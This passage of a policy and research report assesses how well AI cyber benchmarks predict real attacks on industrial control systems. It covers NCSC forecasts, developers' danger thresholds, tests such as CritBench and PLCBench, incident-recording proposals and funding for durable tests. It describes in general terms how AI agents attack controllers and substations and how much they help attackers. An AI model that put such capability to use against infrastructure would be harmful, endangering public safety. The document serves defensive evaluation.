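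It is also unclear how much the attackers needed AI. Suspected Iranian hackers had studied American infrastructure for years, including its controllers. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that attackers might previously have had to obtain a device or work through its technical manuals. AI may have saved them weeks, but they might eventually have carried out the attack without it.

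The power plant's shutdown is ambiguous for a different reason. An intruder can stop a plant by manipulating its equipment, but an owner may also stop it as a precaution after finding an intruder. Sabin notes that the type of plant and the devices involved were still unknown. An attack can also stop production without reaching a controller. Jaguar Land Rover's factories stood idle for weeks after a 2025 attack on the carmaker's computer systems, and Constantin reports direct costs of about £196 million. A useful incident record would therefore give both the stage the attacker reached and the physical loss.

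Attacks on OT may be getting more dangerous even where nobody has reported AI use. *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) describes a new campaign in the US and UK by the group that earlier attacked American water utilities. The security company Palo Alto Networks says the group has moved from defacing monitoring computers to sabotaging computers used for safety processes. PLCBench did not test agents against separate safety systems, so its results help little in judging how much AI would add to such a campaign.

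### Why a good test can make a poor forecast

The number of successful attacks depends on three things:

successful attacks = attempts × chance of reaching the target system × chance of success once there.

Cyber ranges that start the agent inside a network mainly measure the last factor. If a model doubles that chance and its low price leads to ten times as many attempts, successful attacks rise twentyfold. If owners also disconnect nine-tenths of the exposed systems, successful attacks only double, but the test result is the same.

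Attackers' motives affect how often they try to attack. The NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. A criminal who wants a ransom may attack as soon as it becomes profitable, while a government that could black out a city may hold back for years to avoid retaliation. A test cannot show whether a government is unable to attack or is waiting.

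Victims may not know whether an attacker used AI, since a script written by a model can look like any other. The NCSC's recent incidents were unusually easy to recognise because, as Martin reports, the attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs built for authorised security testing that generate a lot of noticeable activity. Quieter attackers would be missing from the count. The count can also rise because investigators get better at recognising AI use. If they recognise one AI-assisted attack in ten at first and three in ten later, the recorded number triples even if the actual number stays the same.

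Warnings can also prevent the attacks they predict. The Five Eyes warning may have prompted some of the patching that followed it. If so, the calm that Martin described in September was partly a result of the warning, so it is only weak evidence that the warning was wrong.

Even so, the dates are consistent with a link between test results and attacks. A closed model first completed *The Last Ones* in April 2026, and an open-weight model, Kimi K3, did so in July. The NCSC says the rise in AI-assisted attacks began in September and attributes attackers' lower costs largely to hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. But this is only one sequence of events, chosen in hindsight, and the frameworks could have spread for other reasons.

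The attackers also do not seem to have needed the abilities that the hardest tests measure, since AI mainly made familiar attacks faster and cheaper. The cost of a successful run on an easy network may therefore predict the next few months of attacks better than the hardest network a model can take over. Few test reports display that cost prominently.

### The NCSC's forecasts to 2028

The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) looks ahead to 2028, drawing on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. The classified intelligence may contain evidence of attackers' intentions that no benchmark can provide, but outsiders cannot check it.

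The agency's main forecasts use fixed terms for probability. On the scale British intelligence analysts share, "likely" means roughly 55–75% and "highly likely" roughly 80–90%.

| By 2028, according to the NCSC | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| Attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure | Highly likely |
| China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations | Highly likely |
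| Attackers will use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale | Likely |

Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, made the forecast about old technology in a June speech, which RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* summarises. This forecast is the most relevant to plants because they keep equipment in service for a long time and rarely patch it. The November reports of AI attacks on familiar weaknesses are early evidence for it.

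The ransomware forecast, which sounds more alarming, could come true without an attack on industrial controllers, because critical infrastructure includes hospitals and finance as well as water and power. For example, it would be correct if criminals used AI-powered malware to lock a hospital's office computers. It could also come true without anyone noticing, if the victim never learned that AI had played a part. The agency announced the forecast in NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), under a headline that described the UK as facing such attacks within two years but left out the probability.

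An earlier NCSC assessment, covering the period to 2027, judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient, and that this would make cyber threats more frequent and intense. Events so far are consistent with this, but the judgement is hard to score because it does not say how large an increase would count. The agency would need to publish many forecasts, each with clear criteria for whether it came true, to show that they are well calibrated. A single success for a forecast at 85% would be almost as likely if the right probability had been 70%. Of 20 independent forecasts at 85%, about 17 should come true.

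### How developers turn scores into decisions

AI developers set thresholds at which a model is dangerous enough to require extra protection. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cyber capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems. It also reaches that level if, given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets from start to finish without human help.

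OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical". AISI's test on Zero Energy supports this rating, mainly under the part of the definition that covers whole attacks, but the test covered only one network, which had no security team.

The best published evidence about "many" systems comes from Irregular's tests of the older GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded against some real products but not against fully hardened targets. The definition gives no numbers for "many" or "hardened", so whether either model has crossed the threshold depends on how those words are interpreted. The rating seems reasonable as a precaution, but it is not an estimate of how often the model could break into well-defended companies.

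The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a "Critical" model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The rating has not kept such models from the public, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly with stronger safeguards, while Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to invited customers. OpenAI's approach gives more defenders access, but it depends more on safeguards working for a very large number of users.

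AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, early enough for the results to influence decisions about safeguards. The British government also addressed possible victims of attacks in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (December 2026), in which Peter Haigh argued that AI progress had changed the risk for every organisation.

Google DeepMind has used a threshold based on how much a model helps an attacker, whereas OpenAI's definition concerns what a model can do by itself. In the February 2025 version of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reached the level of concern for cyber uplift if it could significantly assist high-impact attacks and cut the total resources they required, including money, by a factor of ten or more. A model that never completed an attack alone could still cross this threshold by doing most of a skilled team's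 routine work.

Applying DeepMind's threshold requires an estimate of what the attack would cost without the model. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so the same takeover would have to cost people at least $1,680 for the saving to be tenfold. That buys 28 hours of work at the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues gave for a professional tester. AISI estimated that *The Last Ones* would take an expert about 20 hours and considers Zero Energy significantly harder, so 28 hours is quite possible, but nobody has timed people on Zero Energy.

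The threshold concerns the cost of the whole attack, so even a tenfold saving on the network takeover might not meet it. If the takeover accounts for half the cost, making it free only halves the total. For an industrial attack, the remaining costs could include getting into the office network, learning how the process works and avoiding the operators' attention.

### Should anyone act before the harm appears?

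The main argument for acting on laboratory evidence is that protecting a plant takes time, and an owner who waits until a similar plant is attacked may not have enough time to prepare. The argument is even stronger for a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights, because the developer cannot recall them if attacks follow.

One objection is that undefended simulations overstate the risk. The NCSC has found current AI frameworks easy to detect, and it believes established security practice could have prevented nearly everything it has seen. An organisation that already follows this practice has good reason not to treat a success rate on *The Last Ones* as an estimate of its own risk.

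The objection is much weaker for badly defended organisations, which attackers can seek out. According to Constantin, 88% of incidents at large organisations began with phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on public-facing applications or remote services. None of these requires a model that can defeat a hardened network, and even a noisy attack can succeed if nobody reads the alerts. An undefended range may represent the companies that attackers choose fairly well, even if it represents the average company poorly.

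How much an overestimate matters also depends on the price of acting. A protective measure is worth its cost if

p × L × r > C,

where p is the chance of a damaging attack over the period that the measure covers, L is the loss from an attack, r is the share of the expected loss that the measure prevents and C is its cost. Imagine a plant that would lose £50 million in an attack, and two measures that would each halve the expected loss. Restricting remote access to the controllers costs £20,000, so it is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 0.08%. An early shutdown to install patches costs £1 million and is worthwhile only above 4%.

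If the true chance is 1% but a simulation leads the owner to believe it is 10%, the owner will both restrict access and shut down early. Restricting access is still right at 1%, but the shutdown is a mistake. Laboratory results are therefore enough to justify cheap precautions that do not interrupt the process. Before shutting down early, an owner should want evidence from a test with active defenders and industrial equipment, or from attacks on similar plants.

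The British government has already started to act. Martin's November report on the annual review describes £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses across infrastructure and the wider economy, and £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive agents. The NCSC cites research estimating that malicious cyber activity costs UK organisations £14.7 billion a year, so the combined £130 million would pay for itself by preventing just under 1% of one year's losses. It is uncertain whether it will, particularly for Cyber Shield, since Chismon accepts that nobody has yet made autonomous defence safe enough.

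Finding weaknesses is the safer investment because it is useful even if the forecasts are too pessimistic. Project DROMOS, a government trial of AI for this purpose, was planned to last four weeks. Officials extended it to live government systems, where it found hundreds of possible security problems, some critical.

Restricting a model is harder to justify by the same reasoning, because it also harms defenders who lose access. Before imposing a restriction, a developer would benefit from knowing how many attackers it would stop, since attackers already use open-weight models and illegally resold access.

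### Incident data that could check the tests

To check the tests against real attacks, investigators would have to record incidents in terms that match the test results. Counting AI-assisted attacks more carefully would not be enough.

| What to record | What it would allow |
|---|---|
| The stage each attack reached, including failed attacks | Comparison with the stages where agents stop in tests |
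| How the attacker got in, and which defences were running | Matching each incident to the most similar test |
| The evidence of AI use, and the model if known | Separating confirmed from suspected use, and measuring the delay after a model's release |
| The time of each step and of the first human response | Checking whether defenders have time to approve actions |
| The physical effect, and whether the attacker or the owner caused the stoppage | Comparison with PLCBench's record of the process |
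| The number of organisations attacked, including those that stopped the attack | Calculating a success rate |

No organisation sees all of this. Anthropic could describe the 2025 espionage campaign because the hackers used its model, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor people who run their own copies. Agencies such as the NCSC hear from victims, who may know what broke but not which model the attacker used. Developers and agencies would have to combine their records, probably in confidence, and publish totals that do not identify victims.

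Researchers could then use the tests to predict, for example, that AI-assisted attackers will take over networks without monitored alerts three times as often as similar networks with them. They could also compare AI-assisted attacks with ordinary ones on similar organisations. This comparison would come closer to measuring real-world uplift than anything published so far, although it would not be a randomised trial, and attackers who adopt AI may be more or less skilled than the rest.

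Serious incidents are too rare to show quickly whether test results predict real attacks. If nationally significant incidents occur independently, the NCSC's annual count would have to rise from 80 to about 107 before the increase clearly exceeded chance. Physical disruptions at plants are so rare that even a rise from two a year to eight could be chance.

Failed attacks are more common, so they would reveal a trend sooner. Researchers could also put decoy controllers that run no real process on the internet and record what attackers try. They would know the number of decoys and could see every attempt, so the results would not depend on victims noticing or reporting anything. But decoys attract people who scan the internet for easy targets, and a state preparing to attack a particular power station might never touch them.

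## Which industries can be tracked with public benchmarks, and what is missing?

Outsiders can't repeat some of the most informative industrial tests. AISI runs Cooling Tower itself, and Booz Allen and Frenos tested models privately. To follow progress in one industry, a regulator or company needs a test it can run on each new model.

### Coverage by industry

The table below counts a test if outsiders can download it or rebuild it from public material, or if its creators plan to release a version. "Not searched" means that nobody has properly looked for a test to fill that cell, so one may exist.

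| Industry | Knowledge | Attack | Defence | Human uplift | Physical or service effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Yes: CritBench, for digital substations | Partly: CritBench, on an imitation device | Partly: CritBench, for spotting unauthorised changes | Not searched | Partly: CritBench, for a simulated breaker |
| Water | Not searched | Partly: PLCBench, on tanks | Not searched | Not searched | Partly: PLCBench, for tank levels |
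| Manufacturing | Partly: CyberCertBench, for automation standards | Partly: PLCBench, on tanks and heating | Not searched | Not searched | Partly: PLCBench, for levels and temperatures |
| Transport | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched |
| Health care | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched |
| Telecommunications | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched |
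| Finance | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched |

Electricity has the fullest row, though it relies on a single benchmark, CritBench, whose code and scoring scripts Keppler and colleagues have published. They also describe a study in which Zaboli and colleagues used ChatGPT to look for anomalies in substation messages. Keppler and colleagues consider most earlier work on language models and OT preliminary because it offers no reusable set of industrial tasks.

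PLCBench represents the water and manufacturing industries only loosely. Waterworks and factories both use tanks, and many factories use heating processes, but PLCBench models neither water treatment nor a production line.

General tests don't fill the other rows. Microsoft made CTI-REALM, which tests how well models write detection rules, open source so that others could use it to test models. A hospital could use it to learn how well a model detects attacks on Linux machines and cloud systems, but not attacks on patient monitors.

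A test can also cover an industry but be of little use for tracking it. CritBench and PLCBench may already be too easy to measure the best current models. GPT-5.1 scored 95.1% on CritBench with CritLayer's tools, so a better model could gain only the equivalent of about four of the 81 tasks. GPT-5.5 failed only 10 of its 48 runs in PLCBench. CritBench's scoring scripts are also public and could end up in the training data of later models.

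### Why one score can't stand for every industry

An average across industries can hide the most important result. A model that scores 80% in six industries and 10% in a seventh averages 70%, which doesn't describe its performance well in any of them.

Equipment is one reason to expect such differences. Zhou and colleagues cite Stuxnet and Triton as attacks that showed how hackers can affect physical operations. Stuxnet damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, and Triton targeted the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The attackers wrote each for a particular make of controller, so neither would have worked on the other's target.

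Protocols can differ even within an industry. Besides IEC 61850 messages, CritBench tests IEC 60870-5-104, which grid operators use for remote control. Agents had particular trouble with its strict message order and numerical codes. Keppler and colleagues point out that benchmarks for office systems often assume detailed error messages. A model that depends on such messages may do worse on equipment that doesn't provide them.

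The safe response to danger differs between industries. A railway can usually make a dangerous situation safe by stopping the trains, and many factory machines have an emergency stop for the same reason. But a hospital can't protect a patient by switching off the ventilator, and shutting down a phone network or a power grid causes the outage that its defenders are trying to prevent. A defensive agent that shuts things down when in doubt might therefore do well in a railway test and very badly in a hospital one.

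Security staffing also varies. MITRE (2026), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, describes American infrastructure as relying on a patchwork of operators from local, state and federal government and private industry. A large bank may have people reading security alerts all night, while a small town's water utility may have nobody whose main job is security. An undefended cyber range could therefore be a fair test of attacks on the utility but far too easy to represent attacks on the bank.

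The industries also differ in what counts as harm, and some of the worst outcomes involve no outage at all.

| Industry | What a ten-minute outage might do | Harm without an outage |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Stop lifts, factories and traffic lights | Protection that fails at the next fault |
| Water | Very little, if storage tanks are full | Unsafe water at normal pressure |
| Manufacturing | Spoil a batch | Faulty products that pass inspection |
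| Transport | Delay passengers | A wrong signal |
| Health care | Interrupt urgent treatment | An altered dose or patient record |
| Telecommunications | Block emergency calls | Intercepted messages |
| Finance | Delay payments | Altered payments or balances |

A single measure for all industries, such as hours of lost service, would miss everything in the last column. Each industry needs its own definition of a harmful result, preferably written with the people who run the service.

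### Could general ability predict most of the results?

One could argue that these differences matter less than they seem, because results in every industry depend mostly on a model's general ability. A model that reasons well and writes good code can learn an unfamiliar protocol from a manual, and suitable tools make this easier. PLCBench offers some support for this view, since GPT-5.5 came first on both the easy and the difficult controllers, and at least one run succeeded on each of the 16 pairings of controller and process.

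CritBench's scores allow a rough check of how well one ability predicts another. Across the five models tested, the correlation between scores on configuration files and scores on the live system is about 0.25 without CritLayer and 0.78 with it. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.) At first sight, this suggests that general ability carries over once the tools are good enough.

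But the higher figure depends entirely on GPT-5 nano, which did badly on both kinds of task. Without it, the correlation among the remaining four models with CritLayer is about −0.7, because GPT-5.1 had the lowest score on files and the highest on the live system. That negative correlation also means little, since it comes from only four models. General ability clearly separates a very weak model from strong ones, but we can't tell from these data whether it predicts which of several strong models is most dangerous in a substation. The data also come from one industry, so they are at best weak evidence about prediction across industries.

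To test the reply properly, researchers would have to run the same models on a general benchmark and on one benchmark for each industry, with the same scaffold and budget. Five models would be too few, because a correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.99. With 20 models, the interval would be about 0.55 to 0.92. Most of the models should be strong, since a few very weak ones can produce a high correlation by themselves.

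The researchers could then fit a simple formula for each industry:

log-odds of success = a + b × general ability,

where a reflects how easy the industry's tasks are for models, and b is how quickly success improves as general ability rises. The real test would be to predict the scores of models released later and see how large the errors were.

Even if the formula worked perfectly, a general score alone would not be enough to predict a model's success rate in each industry. Suppose b is 1 in two industries, but a is 0 in one and −2 in the other. A model with a general ability of 1 would succeed 73% of the time in the first industry and 27% in the second. Both rates would rise as models improved, but researchers would have to test in both industries to learn a and b.

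Good predictions would still let testers run the general benchmark on every new model and each industry's benchmark only once or twice a year, to check that the formula held. Testers might also find that general ability predicts which models can get into a network but not which can hold a process in a harmful state, in which case only the physical part would need frequent testing. My guess is that the second outcome is likelier, because office hacking skills vary less across industries than machinery does, but no published data settle the question.

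### What NIST, MITRE and the NCSC have started

In December 2025 NIST announced a $20 million investment in two AI centres run by MITRE, one for manufacturing productivity and one for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberthreats. According to MITRE (2025), the infrastructure centre will work on detecting threats in real time, automating responses, predicting failures and analysing large amounts of data for emerging risks. It can draw on MITRE's tools, which include ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and CALDERA, a program that imitates attackers.

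On 4 August 2026, NIST announced that both centres would support the Genesis Mission, a White House programme to speed up science and engineering with AI. The infrastructure centre is meant to speed up the development and adoption of agents that detect and repair cyberthreats very quickly. NIST names power grids, telecommunications, water treatment, finance and health care as systems to protect.

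That list covers five of the seven industries in the coverage table. It omits transport, and the manufacturing centre focuses on output rather than security. The centre's first project is to produce drones, and it aims to increase production capability tenfold in two years.

It is unclear whether any of this will produce a public benchmark. NIST has said the centres will develop "technology evaluations", and GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI Enabled Research* reports that researchers will evaluate agents for electricity, telecommunications, water and health care. But a NIST spokesperson told Cybersecurity Dive that the focus would be on areas where "collaborative development and pilot testing" could have a significant effect on adoption. A pilot can show that one agent works at one utility. Other developers can't compare their agents with it unless they have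 the same tasks and scoring rules, and neither NIST nor MITRE promised in its announcements to publish these.

A centre set up to get agents adopted also has some reason to choose tests that its agents pass. NIST already has a separate body, CAISI, that could grade the agents. It has voluntary agreements with several leading developers to test their models for national security capabilities.

NIST describes both efforts as two-year sprints. If the length of hacking task that models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it would grow about 34-fold in that time. Tasks suitable at the start could be far too easy by the end, so the centre would need to budget for replacements from the beginning.

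In October 2026, Britain's NCSC announced a new AI chapter in its research problem book. In the announcement, Paul J and Brad A describe frontier AI as "re-writing what is possible for both cyber attackers and defenders". A problem book can draw researchers to a subject, but someone still has to fund and maintain the tests.

### Can exercises provide a human baseline?

An agent that keeps a power station running through 70% of an attack could be excellent or useless, depending on how well people would do against the same attack. Exercises with real industrial equipment seem an obvious way to measure that.

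The largest candidate is Locked Shields, which NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn has run every year since 2010. SANS Institute (2026) describes the power generation system it built for April's exercise. The system had nearly 70 physical control assets, including PLCs, operator screens and workstations, along with 100 virtual machines. The 16 teams had to keep electricity flowing, preserve communication between the office and industrial networks, and avoid disruptions that could destabilise the grid. Teams could also reduce generation through their own mistakes.

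This setting includes much of what the published tests of defensive agents leave out: human attackers, a running process and consequences for bad defensive decisions. But SANS's announcement gives no team scores or response times, so it does not provide a baseline. The organisers may well have the data, since live dashboards showed electricity generation and system health throughout. For each team, they could publish the electricity lost, the time from the first attack to the first useful response, and the number of unnecessary shutdowns.

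Sixteen teams would give only a rough baseline for a yes-or-no result. If eight kept the power on, the 95% Wilson interval for the true success rate would run from 28% to 72%. The amount of electricity lost would be more informative because it would distinguish a one-minute failure from an hour-long one.

Fair comparison is also difficult. Human attackers adapt to the defences they meet, so different teams may face different attacks. National teams that train for an international exercise are probably better prepared than the night shift at an ordinary utility. A team also has many people, while a test may use one agent, though the two could be compared by cost or staff time.

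The organisers could deal with the first problem by reserving part of the exercise for a fixed series of attacks that every team faces. Researchers could later reset the equipment and run the same attacks against an agent. This would measure defence against a predictable opponent, which is easier than defending against a real attacker, but people and agents would at least face the same test. The teams would also have to report whether they had used AI, because the "human" baseline might otherwise include it.

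### Comparing this year's models with last year's

*LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of security benchmarks, warns that results are often sensitive to operating constraints and can be compared only when settings match. It presents the best published scores as references within each benchmark, not to rank results across benchmarks. If a model scored 60% on a water test and 80% on an electricity test, for example, the scores would not show that it was better at attacking electricity systems than water systems.

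Several groups have proposed or used other parts of what long-term tracking requires.

| Requirement | Who proposes or uses it | What an industrial version would need |
|---|---|---|
| Matched settings | *LLM agents security duality* | The same tools, budget, starting access and process readings |
| Stable common tasks | AISI, with 70 tasks for comparisons with older models | A core set for each industry that testers keep for years |
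| Fresh tasks | *CTFusion*, with live competitions | New processes, controllers and configuration files |
| Old and new models tested together | AISI, in its study of token budgets | A few older models in every round |
| A verified starting state | Zhou and colleagues | A reset and check of the equipment before each run |
| Matched attack and defence | Kassianik and colleagues, with one scaffold and cost accounting | Both sides tested on the same plant |

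Benchmarks need some new tasks because models may learn the answers to old ones. But if every task changes, nobody can tell whether the model improved or the test got easier. Live contests regularly supply new tasks in hacking office systems. Industrial contests are rarer, so testers would probably have to write replacement tasks themselves and keep them private until use.

Retesting older models on the new tasks resolves much of the tension. Suppose last year's best model scored 50% on the old tasks, and this year's best model scores 60% on a set in which testers have replaced some of them. If last year's model scores 56% on the new set, six points of the apparent ten-point gain came from the change of tasks and four from the better model.

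Developers often withdraw old closed models, so they cannot be retested. Open-weight models are a more reliable fixed reference, since a tester can store a copy and run it with the same settings ten years later. Two or three models of different strengths would be enough to detect most changes in difficulty.

Testers also need a way to judge how difficult a new task is before any model attempts it. One set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks in the survey uses first-solve time, the time until someone first solved the task, as an objective measure of difficulty. Exercises could provide similar times for industrial tasks. Testers would still need the reference models, because Irregular's results showed that difficulty for humans is an imperfect guide to how models will do.

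Pairing attack tests with defence tests requires a shared list of what attackers do. MITRE's catalogue of attack methods has a version for industrial systems, and the two main industrial benchmarks, CritBench and PLCBench, already refer to it. Keppler and colleagues label CritBench's tasks with the catalogue's categories, and PLCBench's six flags broadly follow its order from discovery to impact. For each method, testers could check whether one agent can carry it out and whether another can detect and reverse it on the same equipment.

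CritBench's labels cover four broad categories (discovery, collection, evasion and impact) but not gaining initial access or moving from machine to machine. A grid showing which of these categories benchmarks cover in each industry would be a more useful guide to what to build next than the coverage table above.

### Who could pay for the tests and keep them going?

Universities built both of the main industrial tests. CritBench comes from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, and PLCBench from Zhejiang University, Xi'an Jiaotong University and the University of Bristol. University researchers have more reason to invent a benchmark than to spend the next five years repairing its scorers and writing replacement tasks.

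Running such a test takes little controller time. PLCBench's 240 runs took 118 hours in total. At that rate, a new model's 48 runs would need about 24 hours, or six hours with all four controllers working at once. Staff, new equipment and new tasks cost more than the runs themselves.

Governments are the most plausible source of money for this. The $5 billion in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) is for the whole programme, which extends to subjects such as chronic disease. NIST's $20 million is more relevant. If half went to the infrastructure centre and lasted two years, each of the five industries NIST names would get $1 million a year. That might pay for a small team and some equipment, but it also has to cover building the agents.

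The NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes Britain's planned network of defensive agents. The officials building it will have to decide which agents they can trust, so they would have a clear use for industrial defence tests. AISI has the most experience of running such evaluations and could host the tests with the NCSC's help.

AI developers and security companies could contribute money too, but they should not control the tasks or the scoring, since the results can affect their sales. A fixed fee for each model tested, paid to an independent host before anyone knows the result, would reduce this conflict of interest.

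Equipment makers and operators have something more valuable than money, which is knowledge of how the equipment behaves. They are understandably reluctant to share it. PLCBench's design suggests a way to divide the work, because Zhou and colleagues made the controller, the process and the scoring system separate parts:

- **Equipment makers** could lend controllers and explain how to restore them to a known state after each run.
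- **Operators** could help describe a typical process, say which conditions would be harmful, and estimate the cost of an unnecessary stop.
- **The host** could combine these parts, choose its own settings and keep the details of each private task to itself.

Several water companies could help design a fictional waterworks that resembles all their plants without matching any of them, so no operator would have to hand over a map of its network. Sharing a real plant's files would be riskier, even with names and addresses removed, because an unusual layout can identify the site.

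Equipment makers also worry that the results could embarrass them. PLCBench's agents had much more trouble with some controllers than with others, and a maker might withdraw if it expected its product to be at the bottom of a public ranking. The host could publish results under code names and tell each maker privately how its own equipment did.

Industries with no suitable test could start with software simulations. Keppler and colleagues describe LLMPot, which uses a language model to set up decoys that imitate industrial protocols and physical processes. Researchers might adapt this approach to build cheap practice targets for an industry such as transport, and operators could check whether these behave sensibly before anyone buys real equipment.
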